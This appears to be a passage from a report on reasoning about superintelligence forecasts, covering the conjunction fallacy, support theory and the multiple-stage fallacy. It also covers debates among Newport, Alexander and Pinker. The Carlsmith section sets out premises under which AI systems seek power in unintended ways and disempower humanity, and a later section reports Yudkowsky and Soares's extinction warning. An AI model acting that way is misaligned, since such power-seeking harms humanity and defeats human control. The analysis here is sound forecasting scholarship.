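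Stanford asks whether we should believe our best theories, but technology forecasters face the same difficulty. Ana can ask how likely an LLM's success would be if brain emulation were about to produce superintelligence first, because she knows roughly what that would involve. She can't calculate an answer for "some method nobody has thought of", because she has no predictions to work from. The 0.4 she used earlier for "soon, by other methods" was partly a guess about methods she couldn't describe.

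A list of known routes helps a little. Genewein and colleagues identify four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which they define as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The last column of the table below assumes that the AGI at the start of each route is an extended LLM.

| Route from AGI | Main uncertainty | Is it a current method? |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power, larger models and more data | How far greater scale still brings greater ability | Yes, if extended LLMs count |
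| Large groups of cooperating systems | What groups can do that their members can't | Yes, if extended LLMs count |
| Recursive self-improvement | Whether the gains accelerate or run out | Depends on what the systems invent |
| A paradigm shift | What the new method is, and when it appears | Only on a broad reading, if at all |

Scaling is the only route for which past data allow a forecast. The report multiplies yearly gains of about 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from more efficient algorithms, and rounds the result down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power. It argues, as Chalmers does, that millions of much faster copies of a human-level AGI could together amount to superintelligence. This argument doesn't explain how to reach AGI, which the report expects to require at least some evolution of today's methods.

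We can't give each route a probability and add them up, because several could contribute at once. For example, self-improvement could produce better algorithms, which could then run on more chips. The list is also incomplete where it matters most, because "a paradigm shift" stands for methods that nobody can yet describe. The report concludes that predicting such shifts and their effects is "near impossible".

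The number of methods we have failed to think of depends partly on how finely we divide them. Someone listing promising methods in 2016 could have named neural networks but not the transformer, which Google researchers introduced the following year. Whether that list missed the most important design of the next decade depends on whether we count the transformer as a new method or as a kind of neural network. The more broadly Ana defines "current methods", the less probability she has to reserve for methods nobody has thought of yet.

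The deadline also makes a surprise less likely, because someone must have a new idea and people or machines must turn it into a working superintelligence, all within nine years. It took about five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. Suppose each year brings a 2 per cent chance of a good enough idea, and development then takes five years. The idea has to come within the next four years, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 per cent. If AI cuts development to one year, the idea has eight years to appear and the probability rises to about 15 per cent.

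Nobody can measure the 2 per cent, and a real estimate would have to account for the chance that known methods get there first. But the calculation shows that a person who expects AI to speed up research should take methods nobody has thought of yet more seriously, even for the years before 2035.

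## How to put consistent probabilities on the claims

Anyone who judges the four claims separately may give them inconsistent probabilities. A common mistake is to give a detailed claim a higher probability than the plainer claim it entails, because the details make the detailed claim easier to believe. The opposite mistake is to break a claim into many steps, multiply their probabilities carelessly and get a probability that is far too low.

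### The Linda problem

In the best-known experiment on the first mistake, Tversky and Kahneman described a fictional woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and she took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the second. This answer breaks the conjunction rule, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and psychologists call the error the conjunction fallacy.

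Tversky and Kahneman argue that people make this error because they judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. When the researchers left out the description and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule. Training in statistics helped, although 36 per cent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the error. Knowing the subject didn't seem to help. In direct comparisons, practising physicians judged an unlikely symptom together with a typical one more likely than the unlikely symptom alone an average of 91 per cent of the time.

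The same thing happens with predictions. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates, which limits the influence of a few very high guesses, was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the suspension and invasion together.

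The detailed forecast got more than three times the probability of the plain one. Raising the plain forecast to 0.47 per cent would barely satisfy the conjunction rule, and it would leave no chance of a suspension without an invasion. If the forecasters thought a suspension was as likely to happen without an invasion as with one, they should have given the plain forecast 0.94 per cent.

Details are especially persuasive when one part of a story explains another. In one study, 58 per cent of students thought a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29 per cent when the question combined one man's heart attack with the age of a second, unrelated man. "LLMs take over AI research and build a superintelligence by 2035" also gives a cause for its outcome. "Someone will build a superintelligence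 by 2035" gives no cause, but it is more probable.

### Did people misunderstand the question?

Critics have suggested several reasons why sensible people might give these answers. One is that people who see "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" might take the plain option to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the plain option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57 per cent of students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Later researchers added "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate option, so nobody had a reason to read the plain one that way. The error became less common, but most people still made it. The psychologist Katya Tentori reviews this work in *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* (2020).

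The word "probable" is also ambiguous. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich and asked them to explain the word to an imaginary person with limited German. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the conjunction rule gave no mathematical explanation. Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that the non-mathematical reading is an intelligent one. People expect a speaker to say only what is relevant, and Linda's description would be irrelevant to a purely mathematical question, so they take "probable" to mean something like "plausible".

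This is a good objection to experiments that ask people to rank statements, but a weaker one to experiments with bets. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice appeared when a die with four green faces and two red ones was rolled 20 times. The instructions didn't mention probability. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could never appear without the shorter one. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer sequence. The longer sequence has a higher proportion of green, so it looks more like what the die would produce.

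"And" can be ambiguous too. An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson used bets whose wording encouraged people to read "and" as requiring both events. People still often violated the rule.

Asking for a number of people instead of a percentage makes a bigger difference. When students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. The error rate fell to 25 per cent when the question asked how many out of 100 men, and to 11 per cent when students also estimated how many men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman think counting people helps us see that one group lies inside another. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think it mainly makes clear that the question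 is mathematical.

Hertwig and Kahneman later tested their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), they asked people how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. Hertwig expected the conjunction effect to disappear if the description read "bank tellers and are feminists", which is hard to misread, while Kahneman expected the effect to remain. The results for Linda favoured Kahneman in two of the three experiments, but those for a second character, James, favoured him in only one.

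Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people, each of whom saw only one version of the question. On average, they estimated that 9.9 of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, but that 18.8 were both bank tellers and feminists. With the stricter wording, the second estimate was about the same, at 19.6. The effect did not appear for James, a rebellious craftsman with artistic parents. The average estimate was 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for people who were both Republicans and artists. So people can still make the error when the question asks clearly about numbers, but whether they do depends on the example.

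Another objection to the Istanbul result is that the forecasters who read about Poland had a possible cause in front of them, while the others had to think of one themselves. The others might have raised their estimates if they had also been reminded of Poland. Each forecaster could therefore have been consistent, with the groups differing only in what came to mind. This is a fair defence of the individual forecasters, and Tversky and Kahneman reserve the word "fallacy" for people who compare the two claims directly. But it doesn't make 0.14 per cent a good estimate, since people who overlook an important cause will set the probability too low. It also doesn't explain the Linda problem, in which the same people saw both options.

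Misreadings probably inflated the original error rates, but they don't explain the whole effect. Thinking more slowly seems to be a partial remedy. In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, Marshall and Meins (2026) found that adults made fewer conjunction errors about people's characteristics when they reasoned aloud. Reasoning aloud did not reduce their errors in a game with poker chips, where they could have calculated the answer.

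### Reporting support instead of probability

Resemblance is a vague idea, and Tentori and her colleagues have proposed a more precise explanation. They think people who commit the fallacy are reporting how strongly the evidence supports a claim, instead of how probable the claim is given the evidence. Carnap distinguished these as two meanings of "confirm". Linda's description strongly supports the claim that she is a feminist, and people let this raise their estimate that she is a feminist bank teller.

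Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013), in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy*, tested this by separating support from probability. In one problem, a person called O. has a degree in violin performance. Participants chose the most probable of three claims:

- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

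The degree is much stronger evidence for the music lessons than for the umbrella, but participants judged the umbrella more probable because nearly everyone owns one. Yet 83 per cent of the errors involved the music lessons, the opposite of what we would expect if people commit the fallacy because the added detail is probable. Similarly, in a problem about a Swiss person, 79 per cent of the errors involved "Swiss and can ski" and 21 per cent involved "Swiss and has a driving licence", although participants thought a licence more probable than being able to ski.

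People may rely on support because they are better at judging it. In a later experiment described in Tentori's review, students judged statements about other students at their university, such as that a male student likes cigars. A survey supplied the correct figures. The students' judgements of how much a person's sex supported each statement were more accurate than their judgements of how probable the statement was, and changed less when they repeated the task about a week later.

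However, the violinist problem has a confound, because music lessons are on the same topic as a violin degree and umbrellas aren't. Chung, Dorst, Mandelkern and Mascarenhas (2025) point out in *The conjunction fallacy* that people may prefer a detail because it is relevant to the conversation. In two experiments, making an added detail more relevant led people to commit the fallacy more often, even though the detail's probability and how well the evidence supported it stayed the same.

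Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, raise a more direct difficulty for the support account. They asked 80 people to rate both support and probability in five problems, including Linda and the violinist. Stronger support did not go with significantly more errors. But all five problems added a detail that was meant to be well supported, so the result is stronger evidence against the claim that errors rise steadily with support than against the claim that supported and unsupported details lead to different numbers of errors. The support account is promising but incomplete.

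None of these experiments concerned superintelligence, but they suggest what might happen when people hear about an impressive LLM. In the earlier example, an LLM's success raised the probability of all four of Ana's claims, with larger gains for more specific claims. The technology claim gained most but remained the least probable. If someone asked Ana for probabilities and she instead reported how much the news supported each claim, she would rank the four claims in exactly the wrong order. Judging the claims by relevance would push her toward the same mistake, because news about LLMs makes a claim about LLMs seem more relevant.

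A simple test of this would be to show people such news, then ask some of them how likely superintelligence is by 2035 and others how likely superintelligence from LLMs is by 2035. Individuals can avoid confusing support with probability by writing down their probability for a claim before and after reading the news. The change measures how much the news supports the claim for them, and the later number is how likely they now think the claim is.

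### Listing the ways something could happen

The same event can also seem more or less probable depending on how we describe it. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to explain this. In their theory, "support" means how strong the evidence for a description seems to someone, not a rise in probability. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for A, and s(B) is the strength for the alternative, the judged probability of A is

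s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the ways A could happen tends to raise s(A), because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes others more vivid. "Death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" therefore seems more probable than "death from natural causes", although they are the same event. Similarly, when Tversky and Kahneman's students rated descriptions of Linda on a nine-point scale, one group gave "bank teller" an average rating of 3.3, while another gave "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" an average of 3.9.

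Suppose the evidence for superintelligence by 2035 seems to have a strength of 2, and the evidence against it a strength of 6. The judged probability is 2/(2 + 6), or 0.25. A friend then lists LLMs, robots that learn from experience, brain emulation and methods nobody has thought of yet. The strength for superintelligence rises to 4 and the judged probability to 4/(4 + 6), or 0.40, although the friend has reported no new discovery. If the friend also lists chip shortages, bans, wars and missing abilities, and the strength against it rises to 9, the judged probability falls to 4/(4 + 9), or about 0.31.

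Listing possibilities can be useful, since finding one that was overlooked is a good reason to change an estimate. But listing only routes to superintelligence will probably make the estimate too high, and listing only obstacles will probably make it too low.

### Two dates for nearly the same milestone

Wording can have large effects on surveys of experts too. The dates of 2047 and 2116 mentioned earlier come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), which surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave 2047. Others answered the same question about every occupation, and their answers gave 2116.

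Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The milestone for occupations should therefore come no later than the one for tasks, but in the researchers' answers it comes 69 years later. Both questions told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, so slow adoption shouldn't account for the gap, as some people suggest it does.

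The questions about occupations may have made respondents think of more obstacles. Before estimating when every occupation could be automated, they estimated dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, and for a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. This explanation is plausible but not established. As in Istanbul, different people answered the two questions, so it's possible that no individual was inconsistent.

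The combined forecasts conflict, though. If there is an even chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047, there must be at least an even chance that they will be able to do every occupation by then. Either date, quoted alone, depends heavily on how the question was worded. A forecaster can catch such conflicts by answering both questions and comparing the answers.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

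People who know about the conjunction fallacy sometimes overcorrect. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave each a probability of 50 per cent, which multiplies out to 1.6 per cent. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but his chance on prediction markets was 74 per cent.

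The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks it usually combines three faults:

- People use the probability of each stage as it looks today, when they should suppose that every earlier stage has already succeeded.
- They forget that the outcome could come about without some of the stages.
- They avoid probabilities near 1, so adding stages can make almost anything look improbable.

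Correlation between the stages makes the first fault serious. Suppose there is an even chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who passes each stage with a probability of 0.9, and an even chance that he is a weak one, who passes each stage with a probability of 0.1. Every stage then looks like a coin toss in advance. But his chance of passing all six is

½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.27

This is 17 times the product of six halves. If he passes four stages, he is almost certainly a strong candidate, and his chance of passing both of the others is about 0.81. The numbers are invented, but they show how a candidate who looks weak at every stage could reasonably become the favourite.

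Yudkowsky adds that we find it hard to change our minds enough when we only imagine such a surprise. Silver could have tried to imagine Trump winning four stages and still pictured the same weak candidate, who had got lucky four times.

The reluctance to use high probabilities matters most in long arguments. Ten stages that each have a probability of 0.98 have a combined probability of about 0.82. Someone too cautious to go above 0.80 for any stage would get at most about 0.11.

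Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages and had left out other routes because he thought they were much less likely. He also wanted more examples before anyone called the approach a fallacy. A commenter said that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used this kind of breakdown all the time.

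Another commenter made perhaps the best point, that the name lumps together breaking an event into stages and making particular mistakes while doing so. But Kaufman's estimate had about 30 stages, and it is very hard to reason well about what the success of each one would imply for the rest.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) gives the best-known estimate of this kind about AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He considers systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems need not be superintelligent. He asks whether by 2070 they will cause an existential catastrophe, which is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

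| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and financially feasible to build such systems | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Some systems in use will seek power in unintended and very damaging ways | 0.65 | 0.14 |
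| This will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The result is about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

His opening premise already combines possibility, cost and date. It is stronger than the claim that such systems are physically possible, but it doesn't say that anyone will build them. Two people could both give it 0.65 for very different reasons:

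| | Nora | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| The systems are physically possible | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| They will be affordable at some time, if possible | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| They will be affordable by 2070, if ever | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Product | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Nora and Omar share an estimate of 0.65 but have different doubts, which the number alone doesn't show. Nora mainly doubts the date, so evidence of faster progress could change her estimate a lot. Omar mainly doubts that the systems are possible at all, so he would learn more from evidence about the limits of intelligence.

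Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so he avoids the simplest mistake. But he accepts that he may not have fully imagined learning that the earlier premises were true. Someone who expects competition to override caution, for example, should expect both strong incentives to build these systems and the use of dangerous ones, and should worry more about careless use once strong incentives have appeared. If updates like this raised the probabilities of three later premises by ten percentage points each, from 0.40 to 0.50, from 0.65 to 0.75 and from 0.40 to 0.50, the total would rise from 5 to 9 per cent.

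Carlsmith also calls his estimate a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. People might, for example, build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. He restated the argument with fewer premises, and in terms of things going well, to check whether the number of premises affected his answer.

He defends the method by arguing that a shorter argument can hide how many things have to go right or wrong. Someone who announces a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe has still made assumptions about dates, incentives and control, but nobody can see which ones to dispute. This seems a good reason to write the stages down, but not a reason to trust the product of their probabilities to within a few percentage points.

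### Starting from exclusive cases

The four claims about superintelligence avoid one of Yudkowsky's problems. Because the claims are nested, there is no way around any of the stages, so multiplying the right probabilities gives the probability of the technology claim itself and not just a lower bound. With the figures from Ana's five cases, the calculation is

0.90 × 0.89 × 0.44 × 0.71 ≈ 0.25

These are her probabilities that superintelligence is possible, that it arrives if it is possible, that it arrives by the end of 2035 if it ever arrives, and that current methods produce it if it arrives by then.

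A common error is to multiply her probabilities for the four claims themselves:

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06

Multiplying the four probabilities would be right for unrelated events, but each of these claims includes the ones before it. Ana's 0.10 chance that superintelligence is impossible has already lowered all four numbers, so multiplying them counts that doubt four times. It also counts the chance that superintelligence is possible but never built three times, and the chance that it arrives after 2035 twice. Ana didn't need to multiply, because her probability for the technology claim was already 0.25.

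It is safer to assign probabilities to mutually exclusive cases and then add them up. Tversky and Kahneman note that this would guarantee consistency, but they think it is often impractical because there are too many cases. Five cases are easy to manage, though. The method also makes Ana consider the alternatives, since she can't raise the probability of "soon, by current methods" without taking the same amount from other cases.

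The results with numbers of people suggest that Ana could start by imagining 100 futures that fit what she knows now and sorting them into the five cases. She can then see that the 25 futures in which current methods succeed by 2035 are among the 35 in which someone succeeds by 2035. The 100 futures are only an aid to thinking, because there is only one real future.

She can then use the conditional probabilities as a check. Her cases imply that if superintelligence arrives by 2035, there is a 0.71 chance that current methods produced it. If that seems too high when she considers it directly, she should move some futures from current methods to other methods, or reconsider how likely early arrival is. The chain is useful here because it has her answer a different question about the same beliefs. Using it as the only method is riskier because small errors accumulate. If she set each of the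 four factors 10 percent too low, she would get 0.16 instead of 0.25.

Consistent probabilities can still depend on how someone divides the possibilities into cases. A person with no strong opinions might give each of the five cases 0.20, which makes the timing claim 0.40. If the same person first divided "later, by any method" into four periods, there would be eight cases at 0.125 each, and the timing claim would be only 0.25. Listing more ways for something to happen has a similar effect. Ana can test for this by assigning probabilities to a few broad cases, then starting again with a finer list and comparing the totals. If they differ much, she has reason to think further before settling on a number.

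The cases also help to repair inconsistent numbers. Ben gave the timing claim 0.50 and the arrival claim 0.40. Raising arrival to 0.50 would satisfy the conjunction rule but leave no chance that superintelligence arrives after 2035. If he gives a later arrival 0.20, he could raise arrival to 0.70 and keep timing at 0.50, or keep arrival at 0.40 and lower timing to 0.20. Both options are consistent, so he has to choose between them by returning to the evidence about whether and when superintelligence will arrive.

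## How to find where a debate confuses the claims

Two people can argue about superintelligence for an hour without contradicting each other, because one defends the claim that it will arrive and the other attacks the claim that it will arrive soon. Three questions help to catch this:

1. Which claim does the argument need?
2. Which claim does the objection count against?
3. What premise would join them?

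If the objection counts against the claim the argument needs, we can ask whether the objection is any good. Otherwise someone has to state the missing premise and defend it.

For example, in a recent exchange with the psychologist Steven Pinker, the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three, but gives no date. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) points out that Alexander and his co-authors considered 2027 the most likely year, which was then about six weeks away.

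Alexander's estimate depends on dangerous AI arriving at some time, while Pinker's point counts against its arriving in 2027. An uneventful 2027 would not necessarily refute even the forecast, because the most likely single year can still be improbable, the authors' median dates were later, and humanity lasts until mid-2030 in the ending that Pinker quotes. To use Pinker's point against Alexander's estimate, we would need a premise such as "the reasoning that produced the wrong date also produced the estimate of extinction".

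Pinker has another objection that doesn't depend on that premise. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes Pinker's view that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. If these limits prevent a machine from far exceeding humans at nearly everything, they count against superintelligence at any date.

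### From brains to a date

The human brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, but not when anyone will build an artificial version. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk, lists the premises behind the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for a dangerous intelligence explosion, and the existence of thinking minds is only the first.

In the comments on *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, a 2025 post by the computer scientist Cal Newport, a worried reader starts from how brains work and ends with a date for superintelligence. Newport complains that people take the arrival of superintelligence as "an article of faith". He compares them to a speaker who tells a bioethics conference how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus without first showing that anyone can clone one. The reader, an AI safety researcher whom another commenter calls Steven, replies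 that brains run on algorithms, "not magic", and that the same algorithms on fast chips would amount to superintelligence. He adds that Alan Turing and I. J. Good "knew it was going to happen eventually".

They couldn't have known that from the brain alone, because "eventually" also requires people to keep trying and nothing to stop them for good. Steven is more careful about dates. He thinks superintelligence "might or might not happen within 20 years", with 50-50 as a reasonable guess. His reasons are that twenty years is long enough for people to invent and develop several new kinds of AI, and that many experts who doubt LLMs still find superintelligence plausible in that time. These are the premises to dispute, and they have little to do with brains. His guess covers the years to about 2045, so it isn't an estimate of the timing claim as this report defines it.

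Another commenter gives a good test for arguments of this kind by applying the same reasoning to mind reading. If the brain is physical, mind reading should be possible too, but he doubts that we are anywhere near it.

### From fast progress to "inevitable"

In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture called "Inside the Event Horizon" at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. The title refers to the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. Introducing the lecture's text in his newsletter, *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) writes that "it's evident we're in the early stages of the singularity".

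Clark mentions that AI has begun to work at the frontier of science, sometimes on its own. That is good evidence of fast progress. The title suggests that it is too late to turn back, but that follows only if no ban, war, shortage or technical limit will stop progress first. Clark may not believe this, since he also asks for "foresight and restraint", and restraint is only worth asking for if people still have some control.

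In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) disputes the claim that superintelligence is inevitable. One can agree with him and still think its arrival 90 per cent likely. Sceptics make their own mistake when they conclude that superintelligence isn't worth discussing because it isn't inevitable. One of Newport's commenters calls talk of superintelligence posturing because "there's no proof" that it will happen. Steven replies that we move a heater away from the curtains even though nobody can prove it will start a fire.

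Alexander's own short argument for arrival is that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and "at some point" AI will exceed human intelligence. This leaves out the premise that progress won't level off first. Alexander expects it to level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling argument that this will happen at any particular point, including just below the human level.

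Sceptics can't simply assume that AI will stop improving before it reaches superintelligence, but not knowing where the limit is doesn't justify certainty that it is high. Suppose AI will stop improving after somewhere between one and ten more generations, with each number equally likely, and that superintelligence takes six. Then the chance of reaching it is one half.

### The first-step fallacy

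The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the term "first-step fallacy" for treating early success as the first part of a continuous path to the goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the term a standard criticism of AI. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Dreyfus's description of people who believe they are "inching along a continuum" that ends in AI, and therefore treat even a trivial advance as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

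The monkey's mistake is easy to see because we know trees have a top, but nobody knows how far LLMs can go. Mitchell's 2021 examples of first-step thinking included a description of GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence. Five years later, that description looks much more plausible, because successors of GPT-3 are solving famous open problems in mathematics. LLMs could still reach a limit before general intelligence.

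An extrapolation deserves trust to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- It measures the thing we want to know about, or something closely tied to it.
- Whatever has driven the trend will keep working over the range in question.
- No new kind of obstacle lies between here and the goal.
- The distance ahead is short compared with the record behind.

Alexander's best prediction met all four. In 2022 the sceptic Gary Marcus noted that GPT-3 failed to work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, Pinker doubted it, and GPT-4 got the sum right. Alexander was predicting the next step for the same kind of system on the same kind of task. In his argument about GPT-9 and beyond, he extrapolates much further.

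It can be hard to tell whether a test measures the right thing. Mitchell describes headlines claiming that computers read better than humans after programs beat people on "reading comprehension" tests. The programs could exploit statistical shortcuts in the questions, so the tests measured less than their name implied. She also warns that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. A trend in mathematics may therefore be weak evidence about common sense. Alexander replies that abilities rise together. He says the AI systems that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, often without special training in those skills.

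Mukunda (2026) disputes the second condition, that the cause of the trend will last, in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. Within three years OpenAI's models went from grade-school mathematics to solving the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Mukunda concedes that projecting this progress forward explains the company's high hopes, but objects that "the more you know, the harder it becomes to learn even more". If so, the same effort brings smaller and smaller gains, which makes an early arrival less likely. This counts against superintelligence arriving at all only if the gains shrink so fast that they never add up to it, or if people stop funding the work.

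### Newport's fairy tale

Steven says he has met many people who reason that if LLMs can't reach superintelligence, then "I guess superintelligence is impossible". The missing premise is that LLMs are the only kind of AI worth considering, and few experts would defend it. François Chollet, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton all doubt LLMs but still expect machines to match or surpass human intelligence.

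A more interesting case is Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He wrote it on 10 September, the day after several Anthropic employees said that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. In the body of the post he keeps several doubts apart:

| Newport's words | What follows if he is right |
|---|---|
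| "We don't even know if they're possible" | The possibility claim is uncertain, but may be true |
| "We have no idea how to create such machines" | Nobody has a workable design today |
| "many, many key technical innovations away" | The timing claim is doubtful, if innovations come slowly |
| "Simply scaling LLMs won't be nearly enough" | The technology claim is false on its narrowest reading |

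All four statements could be true and superintelligence could still arrive in 2050. But the title dismisses superintelligence altogether by calling it a fairy tale. Writers exaggerate in titles, so it would be unfair to judge Newport by his alone, but someone who reads only the title will get a much stronger claim than he defends. The heading of his first point, that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI", fits his reasons far better.

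Later in the post he says AI "is not the same thing as LLMs", and mentions the systems that win games, study proteins and drive cars. This usefully corrects the people Steven describes. It also weakens the claim in his title, because the more other methods can do, the less we can infer from the limits of LLMs about whether superintelligence will ever arrive.

The most important step in Newport's post is from "scaling is not enough" to "many innovations away". If scaling isn't enough, we need at least one innovation. To get to "many", Newport must also assume that LLMs lack many separate things and that improved LLMs won't supply them.

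There's a good case for that premise, because the abilities that critics find missing, from long-term memory to an understanding of causes, may need different solutions. History also gives it some support, since each generation of researchers found obstacles that early successes had hidden. Mitchell recounts that the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s broke down in unfamiliar situations, and that the neural networks of that period couldn't handle complex problems.

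The best part of the case concerns AI's own contribution to AI research. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train models. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature". If he's right, LLMs will refine LLMs, and people will still have to come up with most of the new ideas. This fits Epoch AI's finding that two models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one.

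One innovation can supply several missing abilities, so a long list of missing abilities doesn't necessarily require as many innovations. For example, training LLMs to reason before they answer improved their performance on mathematics, programming and unfamiliar puzzles.

Newport also needs a premise about speed, because a number of innovations isn't a number of years. Suppose the necessary innovations arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and ignore the time it takes to develop them. The chance that enough of them arrive in the nine years to the end of 2035 is then:

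| Innovations needed | One every two years on average | One a year on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | over 99% |
| 5 | 47% | 95% |
| 10 | 2% | 41% |

The rates are invented, but they show how much depends on whether AI speeds up research. If ten innovations are still needed, doubling the rate changes the prospect from remote to serious.

Newport dismisses this possibility by calling recursive self-improvement a "trope" that futurists have repeated since the 1960s, but an idea's age is not evidence against it. He gave a better reason in 2025, when he said that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations. By October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, so he now needs a different reason, and Lambert's is probably the best available.

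### A warning that isn't about LLMs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would wipe out humanity. On their website, they answer the question *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?* with "It isn't clear". They say their warning is about superintelligence, not LLMs in particular, and that other approaches may reach superintelligence soon even if LLMs don't.

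So Newport's point about scaling doesn't refute their main claim, which is that if anyone builds superintelligence, by whatever method, everyone dies. It does count against one way someone might build it. Their claim that superintelligence will come soon needs separate support, and the reason they give is that AI researchers are good at overcoming obstacles. For example, people used to object that LLMs think in a single pass, but LLMs now produce long chains of reasoning and review them. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a present weakness as permanent, but overcoming one weakness is only weak evidence about when researchers will overcome the rest.

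Some of their supporting reasons do depend on how developers train current systems. They discuss LLMs partly to show how little anyone understands the minds that humanity is "growing". Developers grow a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's numbers to reduce its errors. Nobody chooses the numbers individually or can easily tell from them what goals the system will have.

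This reason would apply to almost any large neural network, including one that learned from robots' experience instead of text. It wouldn't apply in the same way to a program that people wrote line by line, or to an emulation of a particular person's brain. Yudkowsky and Soares could still argue that those machines would be deadly, but would need other reasons. So their argument doesn't depend on LLMs, but it does depend partly on how the AI is made. Someone who expects a completely new kind of AI would need a reason to think that Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence about today's systems applies to it.

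### From failed predictions to "never"

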